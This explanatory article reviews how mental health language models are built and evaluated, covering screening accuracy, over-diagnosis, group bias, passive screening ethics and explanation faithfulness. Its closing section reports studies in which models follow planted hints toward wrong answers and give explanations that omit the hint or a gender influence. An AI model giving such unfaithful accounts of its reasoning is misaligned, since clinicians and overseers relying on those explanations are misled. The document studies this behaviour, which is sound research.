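Expert dialogues can teach a model what to do as well as how to sound. Jacobson said, for example, that Therabot should suggest that users with social anxiety face feared situations in small steps. The dialogues also train it to ask about the feeling, rather than return it, when a user declares love for it. But this training leaves the base model's knowledge and most of its other behaviour in place. The researchers also monitored every message during the trial.

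Therabot's budget was unusual. According to the same review, the developers of the chatbot DrBot used 7,000 lines of therapy transcripts, and TeaBot's developers used 240 examples of distorted thinking that psychology students had taken from the CBT literature. The developers of all three products can truthfully say their models were trained on therapy material.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Slingshot AI built its chatbot, Ash. Slingshot trained a general-purpose model on more than 900,000 hours of transcripts from real sessions, equivalent to over a million 50-minute sessions. American mental health services supplied the transcripts with patients' permission, after removing identifying details. The transcripts cover CBT, psychodynamic therapy, motivational interviewing and other approaches, so that the chatbot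 can adapt to a user's preferences.

This first stage resembles MentalBERT's but uses therapy sessions instead of Reddit posts and a far larger model. A model trained only on transcripts can continue a session in the style of an average therapist or an average patient. Slingshot therefore fine-tuned it on selected conversations and used clinicians' annotations and other human feedback to encourage some responses and discourage others. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the aims of this stage as clinical safety, communication suited to an AI, and risk detection. By September 2026 the company had collected 15,500 human annotations.

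Few organisations could repeat this training, because hardly any others have the transcripts. Training on so much material can change a model more deeply than a few thousand examples can, including how it models the course of an hour-long conversation. But neither paper compares Ash with the same base model before it was trained on the transcripts, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the 900,000 hours contributed and how much the later tuning did.

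### Clinical components around a general model: the Limbic Layer

The simplest component of a specialised model is a library of reference documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a developer stores guidelines or leaflets as short passages and converts each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt before the model replies. Developers can update the advice by replacing a document, without retraining the model. The model can still misread or ignore a passage, and its conversational style hardly changes. Jacobson, who has an interest in a competing approach, considers both this method and plain prompting weaker than fine-tuning.

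The British company Limbic makes the Limbic Layer, software that sits between the user and an ordinary LLM. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works in the company's app. Separate machine-learning classifiers first examine the user's message. If they detect signs of a crisis, the system directs the user to crisis support. If the user wants information about a therapy technique, it retrieves a checked text from a curated library. In other cases, it rewrites the LLM's prompt to include the classifiers' findings. The LLM then drafts a reply, which the layer checks before the user sees it.

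During a structured session, the classifiers also look for states of mind that matter for treatment, and the system uses them to choose a CBT exercise. For example, if a user describes lying awake thinking about the next day's meeting, the layer could classify this as worry and select an exercise for it. The LLM would then explain the exercise in words that fit the meeting. Different programs therefore handle the clinical decision and the conversation. According to Limbic's *Our Science*, the output checks can also confirm that the LLM followed its instructions.

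Because the LLM does not change, the company can replace it. Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026), who include Limbic staff, tested the layer with GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*. Clinicians who did not know which system they were judging rated the combined systems' therapy skills 43% higher on average than those of the LLMs alone, and the benefit was similar for all four models.

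A software layer around an existing LLM avoids the expense of training one, but the company must still build the classifiers, label data for them, maintain the library and run several programs for each message. The layer can control which exercise comes next and block an unsuitable reply, but it cannot improve the LLM's judgement. If the classifiers miss a problem, the message reaches the LLM like any other.

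### Specialised models against newer general ones

MentaLLaMA's lead over GPT-4 did not last as general-purpose models improved. *Mental-R1* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared specialised and general models on eight public datasets, again using weighted F1. The comparison included Mental-GLM, a specialised model from 2025, and the team's own model, also called Mental-R1.

| Task | MentaLLaMA | Mental-GLM | GPT-5 | Mental-R1 |
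|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 53.8 | 59.9 | 57.0 | 63.6 |
| Suicide risk level | 22.9 | 37.5 | 43.1 | 50.1 |
| Depression severity (DepSeverity) | 42.0 | 53.6 | 62.2 | 78.9 |
| Depression level (LT-EDI) | 21.5 | 30.4 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 48.5 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 61.8 |
| Stress (Dreaddit) | 75.3 | 76.2 | 72.9 | 80.6 |
| Loneliness | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.4 | 91.6 |
| Loneliness intensity | 14.3 | 18.9 | 22.7 | 38.4 |
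| Average | 44.9 | 51.6 | 53.3 | 65.3 |

GPT-5 outscored MentaLLaMA on every task except stress, where the posts came from a dataset used to train MentaLLaMA. A specialised model keeps the limitations of its base model, which for MentaLLaMA is Llama 2, released in 2023.

Wang and colleagues built Mental-R1, which beat GPT-5 in every comparison, from the open model Qwen3 using reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes several answers to the same post, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored well if its label was correct and its reasoning followed five stages taken from psychology: the event, what it meant to the person, whether they felt able to cope, how they reacted, and their resulting state of mind. Another term in the training objective encouraged varied reasoning in the early stages and confident reasoning in the later ones.

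The method seems to have mattered more than the specialised data. When Wang and colleagues applied ordinary fine-tuning to the same training examples, the average score was 51.6, slightly below GPT-5's. The comparison with GPT-5 also favours Mental-R1, because Mental-R1 was trained on labelled examples from these datasets and GPT-5 was not. On the stress task, Mental-R1 scored 80.6, close to MentalRoBERTa's 81.8 in 2021, although the test posts may differ. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so newer general-purpose models may have narrowed the gap.

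General-purpose models clearly outperform specialised ones on tests of knowledge. In *MHQA*, GPT-4o answered 79.9% of the questions correctly with no special training, against 75.0% for the fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa. *TrustMH-Bench* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six general-purpose models with six specialised ones, two of them medical, on psychiatric questions from the American medical licensing examination. GPT-5.1 came first, and MentaLLaMA answered 24.7% correctly. MentaLLaMA's low score may be partly due to the exam format, which is very different from the posts in its training data. But GPT-5.1 also ranked first at sorting Reddit posts by disorder, on a dataset that was part of MentaLLaMA's training. The specialised models did relatively better in supportive conversation.

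The strongest general-purpose models may perform about equally well on mental health conversations. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) selected 610 mental health conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, and checked the selection with clinicians. They tested 20 models and found the top models statistically tied.

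### Open and proprietary systems

Researchers can download most of the specialised models in these classification and knowledge tests. Ji and colleagues published the parameters of MentalBERT and MentalRoBERTa, Yang and colleagues released MentaLLaMA, and Wang and colleagues have a public repository for Mental-R1. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model on their own computers, test it on new data and retrain it. However, Meta has not published the text used to train Llama 2, and the explanations used to train MentaLLaMA came from ChatGPT, which is closed. MentalBERT and MentaLLaMA are intended for non-clinical use.

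The systems that treat people are harder to examine. Therabot's base models are open, but Dartmouth runs the tuned version on servers it controls, and Valley News reports that only participants in approved studies can use it. The public can download Ash, but its corpus of transcripts is private. The Limbic Layer is proprietary and often runs on top of a proprietary LLM, so an outside researcher cannot tell which of the two caused a poor reply.

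## Detecting mental illness from text

Screening text for mental illness takes four steps. A model receives the text, which might be a diary, an interview transcript or a week of chat messages. It returns a label such as "depressed", or a number such as an estimated PHQ-9 score of 13. Someone sets the threshold at which the system flags a person. A clinician or an app may then act on the flag. Most research concentrates on the first two steps, but the threshold and the choice of people to screen largely determine how many flags are correct.

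*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Slingshot AI, the company behind Ash. The team replaced the part of the open model Qwen 3.5 that chooses the next word with one that outputs a single number. They then trained the model mainly on the first week of conversations by 3,111 Ash users who had completed a PHQ-9 before they started. It estimates a PHQ-9 score from the conversation alone, and the system flags users whose estimated score reaches the threshold of 10.

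### Posts, scores and diagnoses

Researchers use the phrase "detecting depression" for three different tasks, and success at one says little about the others.

Classifying a post does not assess its writer's health. Levkovich and Omar (2024), in *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*, reviewed 29 studies, most of which sorted social media posts by whether they expressed suicidal thoughts. Many of the studies reported accuracies above 90%, but Levkovich and Omar had serious doubts about how far 22 of them applied elsewhere, mainly because the posts came from particular platforms, languages or groups of people.

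Estimating a questionnaire score means predicting a person's answers, which are imperfect. Tieleman and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to compare 750 users' conversations with their PHQ-9 answers. It found that the conversations directly contradicted the score for 10% of users, and for 33% of those who reported minimal symptoms.

Diagnosing a mental illness takes more information than a questionnaire score provides. A clinician has to establish how long the symptoms have lasted and how far they disrupt the person's life, and rule out other causes, such as a medicine, a physical illness or a different disorder. Someone who scores 15 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, may have major depression, but may instead have bipolar disorder or an underactive thyroid. The usual research standard is a structured clinical interview, in which a trained interviewer works through the diagnostic criteria.

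### What the pooled figures show

Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Lowering the threshold score for flagging someone raises sensitivity but reduces specificity, so neither figure means much alone. Many papers therefore report the AUC (area under the curve), which covers every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

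In a study of personal diaries, a fine-tuned model detected depression with 90% accuracy and 95.5% specificity, according to *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment*. Its sensitivity was only 62%, a figure Tieleman and colleagues give in their comparison with earlier work. A version without fine-tuning found 93% of the depressed writers but raised more false alarms.

Leung and colleagues could pool sensitivity and specificity from only eight of the 29 screening studies they reviewed. They analysed three generations of OpenAI's models separately. The brackets in the table give 95% confidence intervals.

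| Model | Estimates | Sensitivity | Prediction interval | Specificity | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0.83 (0.38–0.97) | 0.02–1.00 | 0.77 (0.52–0.91) | 0.10–0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0.70 (0.13–0.97) | 0.00–1.00 | 0.96 (0.95–0.96) | 0.95–0.96 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 0.61 (0.33–0.82) | 0.10–0.96 | 0.94 (0.88–0.96) | 0.87–0.96 |

The prediction interval for GPT-4's sensitivity runs from 0.02 to 1.00, so the model might find nearly every case in a new clinic or almost none. A prediction interval is the range where the result of one new, similar study would probably fall, which is what a clinic considering the model needs to know. A confidence interval describes the uncertainty about the average across studies.

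The intervals are wide partly because the studies had little in common. They covered depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicide risk, and their texts ranged from women's accounts of giving birth to constructed cases. Some compared the model's results with a psychiatrist's diagnosis and others with a questionnaire cut-off. The one very narrow interval, for GPT-3.5's specificity, is not very reliable because it is based on four estimates that differed substantially. Newer models have superseded all three.

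### Why most flags can be wrong

A person who has been flagged wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the people screened:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a service screens 1,000 people with a test that has GPT-4's pooled sensitivity and specificity. If 10% have the condition, the test correctly flags 83 of those 100 people and wrongly flags 207 (23%) of the other 900. The PPV is therefore 83 out of 290, or about 29%. The table shows the same test at three levels of prevalence.

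| Prevalence | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed cases | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 228 | 2 | 3.5% |
| 10% | 83 | 207 | 17 | 29% |
| 50% | 415 | 115 | 85 | 78% |

At a prevalence of 10%, GPT-3.5's pooled figures would give 70 correct flags and 36 false alarms, a PPV of 66%. The older model's flags would be correct more often, but it would miss 30 people instead of 17. Which model is better depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm that leads to a short conversation with a nurse does much less harm than one that leads to unnecessary treatment.

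High prevalence can make a model look better than it is. Tieleman and colleagues tested their model on 422 users and report a positive predictive value (PPV) of 91% at the threshold of 10. But about 80% of those users had scores of 10 or more, so flagging everyone would have given a PPV of 80%. The model's sensitivity was 0.92 and its specificity 0.64. If its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same in a population where 10% of people scored that high, the PPV would be about 22%.

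Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026), in *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, tested detection at a more ordinary prevalence, using recordings of 1,108 American primary care visits in which 22.8% of the patients had PHQ-9 scores of 10 or more. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, estimated each patient's risk from a transcript. It flagged 74% of the patients with high scores, and 40% of its flags were correct, or roughly 187 correct flags and 283 false alarms.

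Doctors are not very accurate at detecting depression either. Chen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which primary care doctors recognised about half of their depressed patients, with a PPV of 42% at a similar prevalence. On those figures, the model would find more cases, and about the same proportion of its flags would be false alarms. However, the doctors' results come from different patients, and Chen and colleagues chose the model's threshold on the same visits they used to test it, which tends to overstate performance.

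### Interviews, chats and recorded visits

Models estimate questionnaire scores best when people are asked to describe how they feel. *Beyond rating scales* (Kjell, Kjell and Schwartz, 2023) reports a correlation of up to 0.85 between language-based scores and rating scales, for answers to open questions about a person's state of mind. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Tieleman and colleagues obtained 0.67 from conversations with Ash. They cite correlations of 0.45 or lower for psychotherapy transcripts, and between 0.29 and 0.39 for Facebook posts and text messages. People mention their symptoms much less when writing to friends, which may help explain the lower figures, but the ranking is rough because the studies used different scales and models.

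The Ash model's estimates of PHQ-9 scores were off by four points on average, but they were skewed towards the middle of the scale, so results at both ends were poor. The model placed only one of 29 users with minimal symptoms in the correct severity band, and only 51 of 127 with severe symptoms. It placed most of the other severe cases one band too low. A change of five points on the PHQ-9 usually counts as clinically meaningful, so an average error of four makes it hard to tell whether an individual user is getting worse. All the researchers work for Slingshot and own shares in it, and the data are not public.

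Using interviews from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, Lee, Han and Woo (2026), in *Interpretable depression assessment using a large language model*, reduced the average error to 2.91 points on the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24 that has no item on suicidal thoughts. Results on that corpus should be read with caution, because an earlier analysis cited by Tieleman and colleagues found that the accuracy of many models came from the interviewer's scripted prompts rather than from what the participants said.

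Something similar may have happened in the primary care recordings. GPT-OSS achieved an AUC of 0.74 with either the staff's or the patient's side of the conversation alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that doctors unconsciously adapt their language to depressed patients. A simpler possibility is that some doctors already knew about the depression and were discussing it, in which case the model would partly be detecting patients their doctors had already recognised.

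*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models, including GPT-5 Mini, could detect mental illness from transcripts of 555 interviews. People talked about recent stressful experiences, and the interviewers did not ask about symptoms. The study checked the models' decisions on each condition against a structured diagnostic interview with each person, which is a stricter standard than a questionnaire. The table compares the best model's accuracy with that of a rule that gives everyone the more common answer.

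| Condition | People with it | Best model | Same answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety disorder | 27% | 72% | 73% |
| Major depression | 15% | 86% | 85% |
| PTSD | 23% | 81% | 77% |
| Any current disorder | 52% | 65% | 52% |

An accuracy of 86% for depression is barely better than the 85% that would come from labelling everyone as not depressed. The models did pick up some information, scoring between 0.16 and 0.38 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which corrects for this imbalance between the groups and gives 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions.

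Zhu and colleagues also examined the short justifications that GPT-4.1 Mini wrote with its answers. When the model missed a case of anxiety or PTSD, its justification often listed clear symptoms but also mentioned that the person was coping, still working or had supportive friends. These justifications may not reflect how the model reached its answers, but the pattern suggests that a screening tool could overlook ill people who say they are coping. Clinicians also consider coping, because most diagnoses require distress or impairment, but it is a poor reason to forgo further questions at the screening stage.

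### Clinical records and constructed cases

In clinical notes, a professional has already asked the questions and recorded the important answers. Leung and colleagues report high sensitivity and specificity for detecting depression in one small set of hospital notes. They also count diagnosis from psychiatric admission notes among the better results, citing *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which used 9,923 inpatient records. These results suggest that models can organise what clinicians have found, but they do not show that a model could have found it by talking to the patient.

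Models have done well on vignettes about obsessive-compulsive disorder and childhood anxiety, sometimes better than the professionals they were compared with. Patients' own accounts can be harder to classify. In one study in Leung and colleagues' review, a model used to detect PTSD in women's birth stories produced few false positives but missed many cases.

The models were weaker on disorders that depend on when symptoms began and how long they have lasted, such as acute stress disorder and peripartum depression. Acute stress disorder shares many symptoms with PTSD and differs mainly in timing. Clinicians diagnose it in the first month after a traumatic event and PTSD only later. Peripartum depression is a depressive episode that begins during pregnancy or soon after birth. A model that matches a list of symptoms to a disorder can easily get these wrong, because symptoms alone do not distinguish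 them from similar disorders.

*Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues, 2026) tested the step before diagnosis, in which a clinician records which symptoms a patient has. An actor played patients with depression, mania and schizophrenia. Ten models received the transcripts, while 108 mostly early-career clinicians in Germany watched the videos. Both groups rated each of 100 symptoms as "present", "absent" or "not assessable", and a panel of three experts set the correct answers.

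GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts on 72% of the symptoms, while the average clinician agreed with them on 68%. GPT-5.1 scored 81% for depression and 60% for schizophrenia, compared with averages of 79% and 58% for the clinicians. Clinicians tended to give a definite answer when the experts thought the interview did not allow one. GPT-5.1 more often called a symptom "not assessable" when the experts had marked it absent, partly because a transcript does not show restlessness or a blank face. In the schizophrenia interview, GPT-5.1 was wrong on all nine symptoms that depend on observation. The study used only three interviews, all acted, so the small lead over the clinicians may not hold for real patients.

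### Over-diagnosis

Models asked to diagnose a patient tend to name too many disorders. *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, San Francisco, that used 93 teaching cases from a companion to DSM-5-TR, the American diagnostic manual. When simply asked for the diagnoses, GPT-4o found 77% of the correct ones, but only about 40% of the diagnoses it gave were right.

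The researchers then turned expert decision trees into a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a symptom had lasted a certain time. The model answered each question from the case description, and its answers determined the path through the tree to a diagnosis. This raised the PPV to about 65% and lowered the sensitivity to 71%. Karthik Sarma, who led the work, told Dolan that real diagnosis is much harder than these cases and that he would expect much worse results in practice.

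The same group repeated the test with newer models and 106 cases in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026). They compared two ordinary models with two reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. They also tried a checking procedure, in which they showed the model two of its own diagnoses at a time and asked whether the patient needed both or whether one was better explained by the other.

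| Model | Diagnoses given | Wrong | PPV | PPV after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 257 | 133 | 53% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 | 233 | 108 | 57% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 213 | 86 | 63% | 67% |
| o3-pro (reasoning) | 183 | 48 | 76% | 78% |

The correct number of diagnoses was 163. Reasoning and checking each reduced the number of wrong diagnoses without a statistically significant change in sensitivity. Over-diagnosis therefore depends partly on how a developer sets up the task, and newer models seem less prone to it.

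One of the 106 cases described somebody with no disorder, and every model gave that person at least one diagnosis. The prompt stated that the patient had one or more disorders, so the researchers are partly responsible for the error. But a worried person who asks a chatbot which disorder they have also assumes they have one. Teaching cases cannot show how often models would make this error with ordinary users, because nearly everyone in the cases is ill and a much larger share of ordinary users would have no disorder.

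### Differences between groups

Rai and colleagues, in a study cited by Tieleman and colleagues, found that a model trained on White users' Facebook posts predicted depression much less accurately for Black users. Its estimates correlated with depression scores at 0.39 for other White users and 0.13 for Black users, which means it accounted for about 15% of the variation in scores in the first group and under 2% in the second.

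In the interviews studied by Zhu and colleagues, all five models judged depression more accurately in men than in women. Llama 3 was right for 89% of the men and 72% of the women. This gap may reflect different rates of depression in the two groups rather than bias in the model. If fewer of the men were depressed, a model that usually answers "no" would be right about them more often. Comparing sensitivity between the groups would be more informative than comparing accuracy.

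The differences by race depended on the model. For anxiety, GPT-5 Mini was right for 69% of White participants and 56% of the others, while GPT-4.1 Mini was right for 71% of both groups. Because more than three-quarters of the participants were White, Zhu and colleagues had to combine everyone else into one category, which could hide differences within it. A clinic cannot assume that a fairness result for one model applies to another, even from the same company. Results can also differ by language, and GPT-4o tended to underestimate depression more often in Chinese than in English.

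### Predicting who will get worse

Nearly all of this research compares a text with the writer's condition around the time it was written. *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms* (Hur, Heffner and colleagues, 2024) instead followed people for three weeks. In two studies, with 179 and 288 participants, the researchers turned the nine PHQ-9 items into neutral open questions. Participants wrote for less than ten minutes on average, and ChatGPT rated how positive and how negative each answer was.

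People who wrote more negatively tended to have higher PHQ-9 depression scores three weeks later, even allowing for their initial scores. ChatGPT's ratings agreed almost perfectly with human ratings. A standard program that counts emotional words did not predict the change in scores, perhaps because it ignores context.

When Hur and colleagues used human ratings to predict each person's change in score, their predictions correlated with the actual change at 0.43 in the first study and 0.17 in the second. Correlations of this size may help researchers study groups, but they are too weak to predict whether a particular person is about to become depressed. The participants also came from the general population, so the result may not apply to patients in treatment.

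### Screening people who did not ask for it

A model can estimate a person's score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, from words they wrote or spoke for another purpose, whereas someone who fills in the questionnaire knows what it measures and can leave it blank. Tieleman and colleagues propose such estimates for users of mental health apps, and Chen and colleagues propose them for recordings of medical visits. These recordings are becoming common as clinics adopt software that writes doctors' notes.

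The main argument for such passive screening is that questionnaires miss many of the people who most need help. Tieleman and colleagues cite research in which participants with more severe depression were more likely to drop out of app studies early. Those who did not improve also stopped answering sooner, which made the average recovery look better than it was. In clinics, repeated forms take time, and stigma leads some patients to hide their symptoms.

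Stigma is also an argument against detecting mental illness from text. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that patients withhold information because they fear losing control over what happens to them or do not trust the people asking. A system that infers depression from their other remarks takes away their choice not to disclose it. They may never learn of the estimate, and so may have no chance to correct it. If a platform scanned a million people for a condition that affects 1% of them, with GPT-4's pooled accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 228,000.

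Researchers have already estimated PHQ-9 scores for people who never took the questionnaire. To get more training examples, Tieleman and colleagues randomly sampled 3,000 Ash users and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate scores from the conversations of those who had exchanged at least ten messages. They kept 521 of these estimates and later used their own model to score another 1,892 users. An independent ethics board had classed the study as exempt. The team used these scores to train a model, but the same procedure could just as easily produce a list of users who seem depressed.

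Services can keep some of the benefit of detection and still leave people a choice. An app could ask permission before it estimates anything, and offer the user a PHQ-9 depression questionnaire if the estimate is high. In a clinic, an alert could prompt the doctor to ask about mood during the visit, and the patient could decide how much to say.

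## Whether a model can explain its judgement

A doctor who receives an alert that a patient may be depressed needs to know what prompted it. The doctor may discount an alert based on broken sleep if the patient has a newborn baby, but will want to ask more if it is based on remarks about feeling worthless. Reasons also help clinicians catch mistakes, such as attributing a mother's symptom to the patient. *The Opportunities and Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health* (Lawrence, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) recommends that mental health models be able to explain their output and that people oversee them.

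An LLM can give a convincing explanation of its judgement that is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the answer. Suppose a man writes that he sleeps badly, avoids his friends and has told his therapist about it. A model labels him "depressed" and cites his sleep and his withdrawal. A researcher then deletes the remarks about sleep and friends, and the label stays the same. When she deletes only the mention of a therapist, it changes to "not depressed". The model has learned that people who mention therapists usually belong to the depressed group in its training data. It may therefore miss depressed people who have never had treatment, and a clinic that believed its explanation would not expect this.

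### How raters scored early explanations

In *Towards Interpretable Mental Health Analysis with Large Language Models*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT-3 to judge whether social media posts showed depression or stress, and to explain each answer. Three PhD students scored every explanation from 0 to 3 for fluency, reliability (how well the evidence supported the label), completeness and overall quality. A domain expert, a PhD student in quantitative psychology, then checked the scores.

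Raters scored the explanations that ChatGPT and InstructGPT-3 gave for 121 posts both models had classified correctly. ChatGPT's explanations averaged almost 3 for fluency, over 2.7 for reliability and over 2.5 for completeness, while InstructGPT-3's averaged less than 1 for fluency and less than 0.5 for completeness. ChatGPT's explanations for another 42 posts, which it had misclassified, were about as fluent, but more than half scored below 1 for reliability. The raters agreed closely about the fluency of ChatGPT's explanations (kappa 0.94), but less about their reliability (0.53) and overall quality (0.36).

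For MentaLLaMA, Yang and colleagues had three PhD students in quantitative psychology rate 200 explanations on a similar scale. The averages were above 2.2 for consistency, reliability, "professionality" (whether the evidence made sense psychologically) and overall quality. MentaLLaMA scored about the same as ChatGPT on consistency and reliability but much lower on professionality.

These ratings measure how persuasive an explanation is. The raters could compare it with the post and the label, but they did not know how the model had reached the label. In the invented example, the explanation about sleep and friends would score close to 3, and the model's true reason, that the man mentioned a therapist, would score close to 0.

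Details of the studies also give reason to doubt that these explanations were faithful. Both ChatGPT and MentaLLaMA gave the label first, and because an LLM generates text one token at a time, the explanation could not have influenced the label. MentaLLaMA had also learned from explanations that ChatGPT wrote after receiving the labels, so its training examples were justifications. In the earlier study, changing "any" to "very severe" in the question about stress raised ChatGPT's F1 score from 53 to 72 out of 100. The wording affected the answers, but an explanation that discusses only the post would not reveal this.

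### Word scores, quotations, symptoms and rules

Word-level attribution gives each word a score for its effect on the answer. Two common methods, LIME and SHAP, alter the input and measure how the output changes. LIME removes many combinations of words and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a reward among cooperating players. A word's SHAP score is its average effect over all the orders in which the words could be added to the text.

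Suppose a model estimates the probability of depression from a text as 0.2 without the words "not" and "hopeless", 0.9 with "hopeless" alone, 0.2 with "not" alone and 0.3 with both. "Hopeless" raises the probability by 0.7 if it is added first and by 0.1 if it is added after "not", so its score is the average, 0.4. "Not" changes the probability by 0 if it is added first and by −0.6 if it is added after "hopeless", so its score is −0.3. The calculation is correct, but a clinician who sees "hopeless" highlighted as a sign of depression may overlook that the patient wrote "not hopeless".

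*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIME and SHAP show which features influenced a prediction but not what association the model has learned. A high score for the word "friends" could reflect loneliness or just a phrase common on one website. Readers tend to supply a sensible clinical explanation themselves.

A model can instead quote the passages that support its judgement. The clinician can quickly check that the patient wrote them, which exposes invented evidence. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) compares models' explanations with passages and symptoms that clinical experts marked in social media posts. It uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement with clinical reasoning, but a model could quote the same passages as an expert and still have based its judgement on something else.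 A model could also quote several bleak sentences and leave out the one showing that they describe a period ten years ago.

Scoring symptom by symptom makes a judgement easier to dispute. In a study by Lenz and colleagues, GPT-5.1 rated 100 symptoms in acted interviews and gave a reason for each rating, so a psychiatrist could identify exactly where they disagreed with the model. The researchers also simulated using the model to settle disputes between pairs of clinicians, who disagreed on 35.5% of the ratings. Adopting GPT-5.1's rating raised accuracy on the disputed symptoms by 27 percentage points for depression and 11 for schizophrenia, compared with choosing between the two clinicians at random. Adopting a board-certified clinician's rating raised it by 21 points for depression and 18 for schizophrenia.

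A correct list of symptoms does not show that the model based its diagnosis on them. A model that produces both in one reply may form an overall impression first and then rate the symptoms to fit it.

Expert-written decision rules solve this problem by fixing the route from symptoms to diagnosis. With the decision trees that reduced GPT-4o's over-diagnosis, for example, the path through the tree accurately shows how the model's yes-or-no answers led to the diagnosis. *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning* (Sarma, Hanss and colleagues, 2026) tested the trees with three models. The trees raised the positive predictive value in all six experiments but significantly reduced sensitivity in four.

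The path does not explain why the model answered "yes" or "no" to each question, and a path with a mistake at the first question looks as orderly as a correct one. Dolan reports that the models misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts that feel alien to the person who has them, until the researchers reworded the questions. If a model answers each of five questions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get all five right only about 77% of the time.

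### Testing faithfulness

Researchers test a model's explanation by changing the input or the written reasoning and running the model again. If they remove a fact that the explanation cites and the answer stays the same, the fact may not have mattered. If they change a fact that the explanation omits and the answer changes, the explanation was incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments on Claude models in which researchers cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If a mistake has no effect on the final answer, the model probably did not depend on that step.

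Most of the recent clinical tests use questions from general medicine. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six models 150 questions in the style of the American medical licensing examination and asked them to list the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question to see whether the answer changed. In one case, about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, GPT-4o-mini cited five concepts. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the baby's unusual facial features did not. Three of the five concepts affected the answer, compared with 23.3% of cited concepts across all models and questions. The figure for symptoms was only 19.2%, which is a concern for psychiatry, where symptoms are most of the evidence.

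Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 questions. The models had to quote part of the question exactly in each reasoning step, and the researchers then hid the quoted passages one at a time. Hiding a passage changed the answer only about 10% of the time, so even an accurately quoted passage may have had little influence on the answer.

Removal tests can make explanations look less faithful than they are. If a patient has eight symptoms of depression, a careful psychiatrist would not change the diagnosis because one was removed from the record. This may be why the cited concepts mattered less often when the models in Bolla and colleagues' study were right (21%) than when they were wrong (40%), since easy cases often contain more evidence than a diagnosis needs. Random variation has the opposite effect. If a model's answer varies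 from run to run, it may change by chance after a concept is removed, and the test will count the change as evidence that the concept mattered.

A clearer test is to plant a hint and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. Afolabi and colleagues labelled a wrong option as correct in a line added to each question. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but usually followed it anyway. A referral letter that names the wrong disorder might influence a model in the same way.

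Evidence is mixed on how faithfully reasoning models explain their answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which these models used hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time, and research that found reasoning models more faithful than other models. Their written reasoning is therefore an incomplete record of how they reached an answer, even when it is long.

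Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a way to find influences that explanations omit. A second LLM changes one concept in the question and keeps everything else the same. The researchers measure how much each concept shifts the answers and how often the explanations mention it, and the correlation between the two is the faithfulness score. In their introductory example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time, and when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills but never gender. On medical questions, the researchers found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had influenced the answer.

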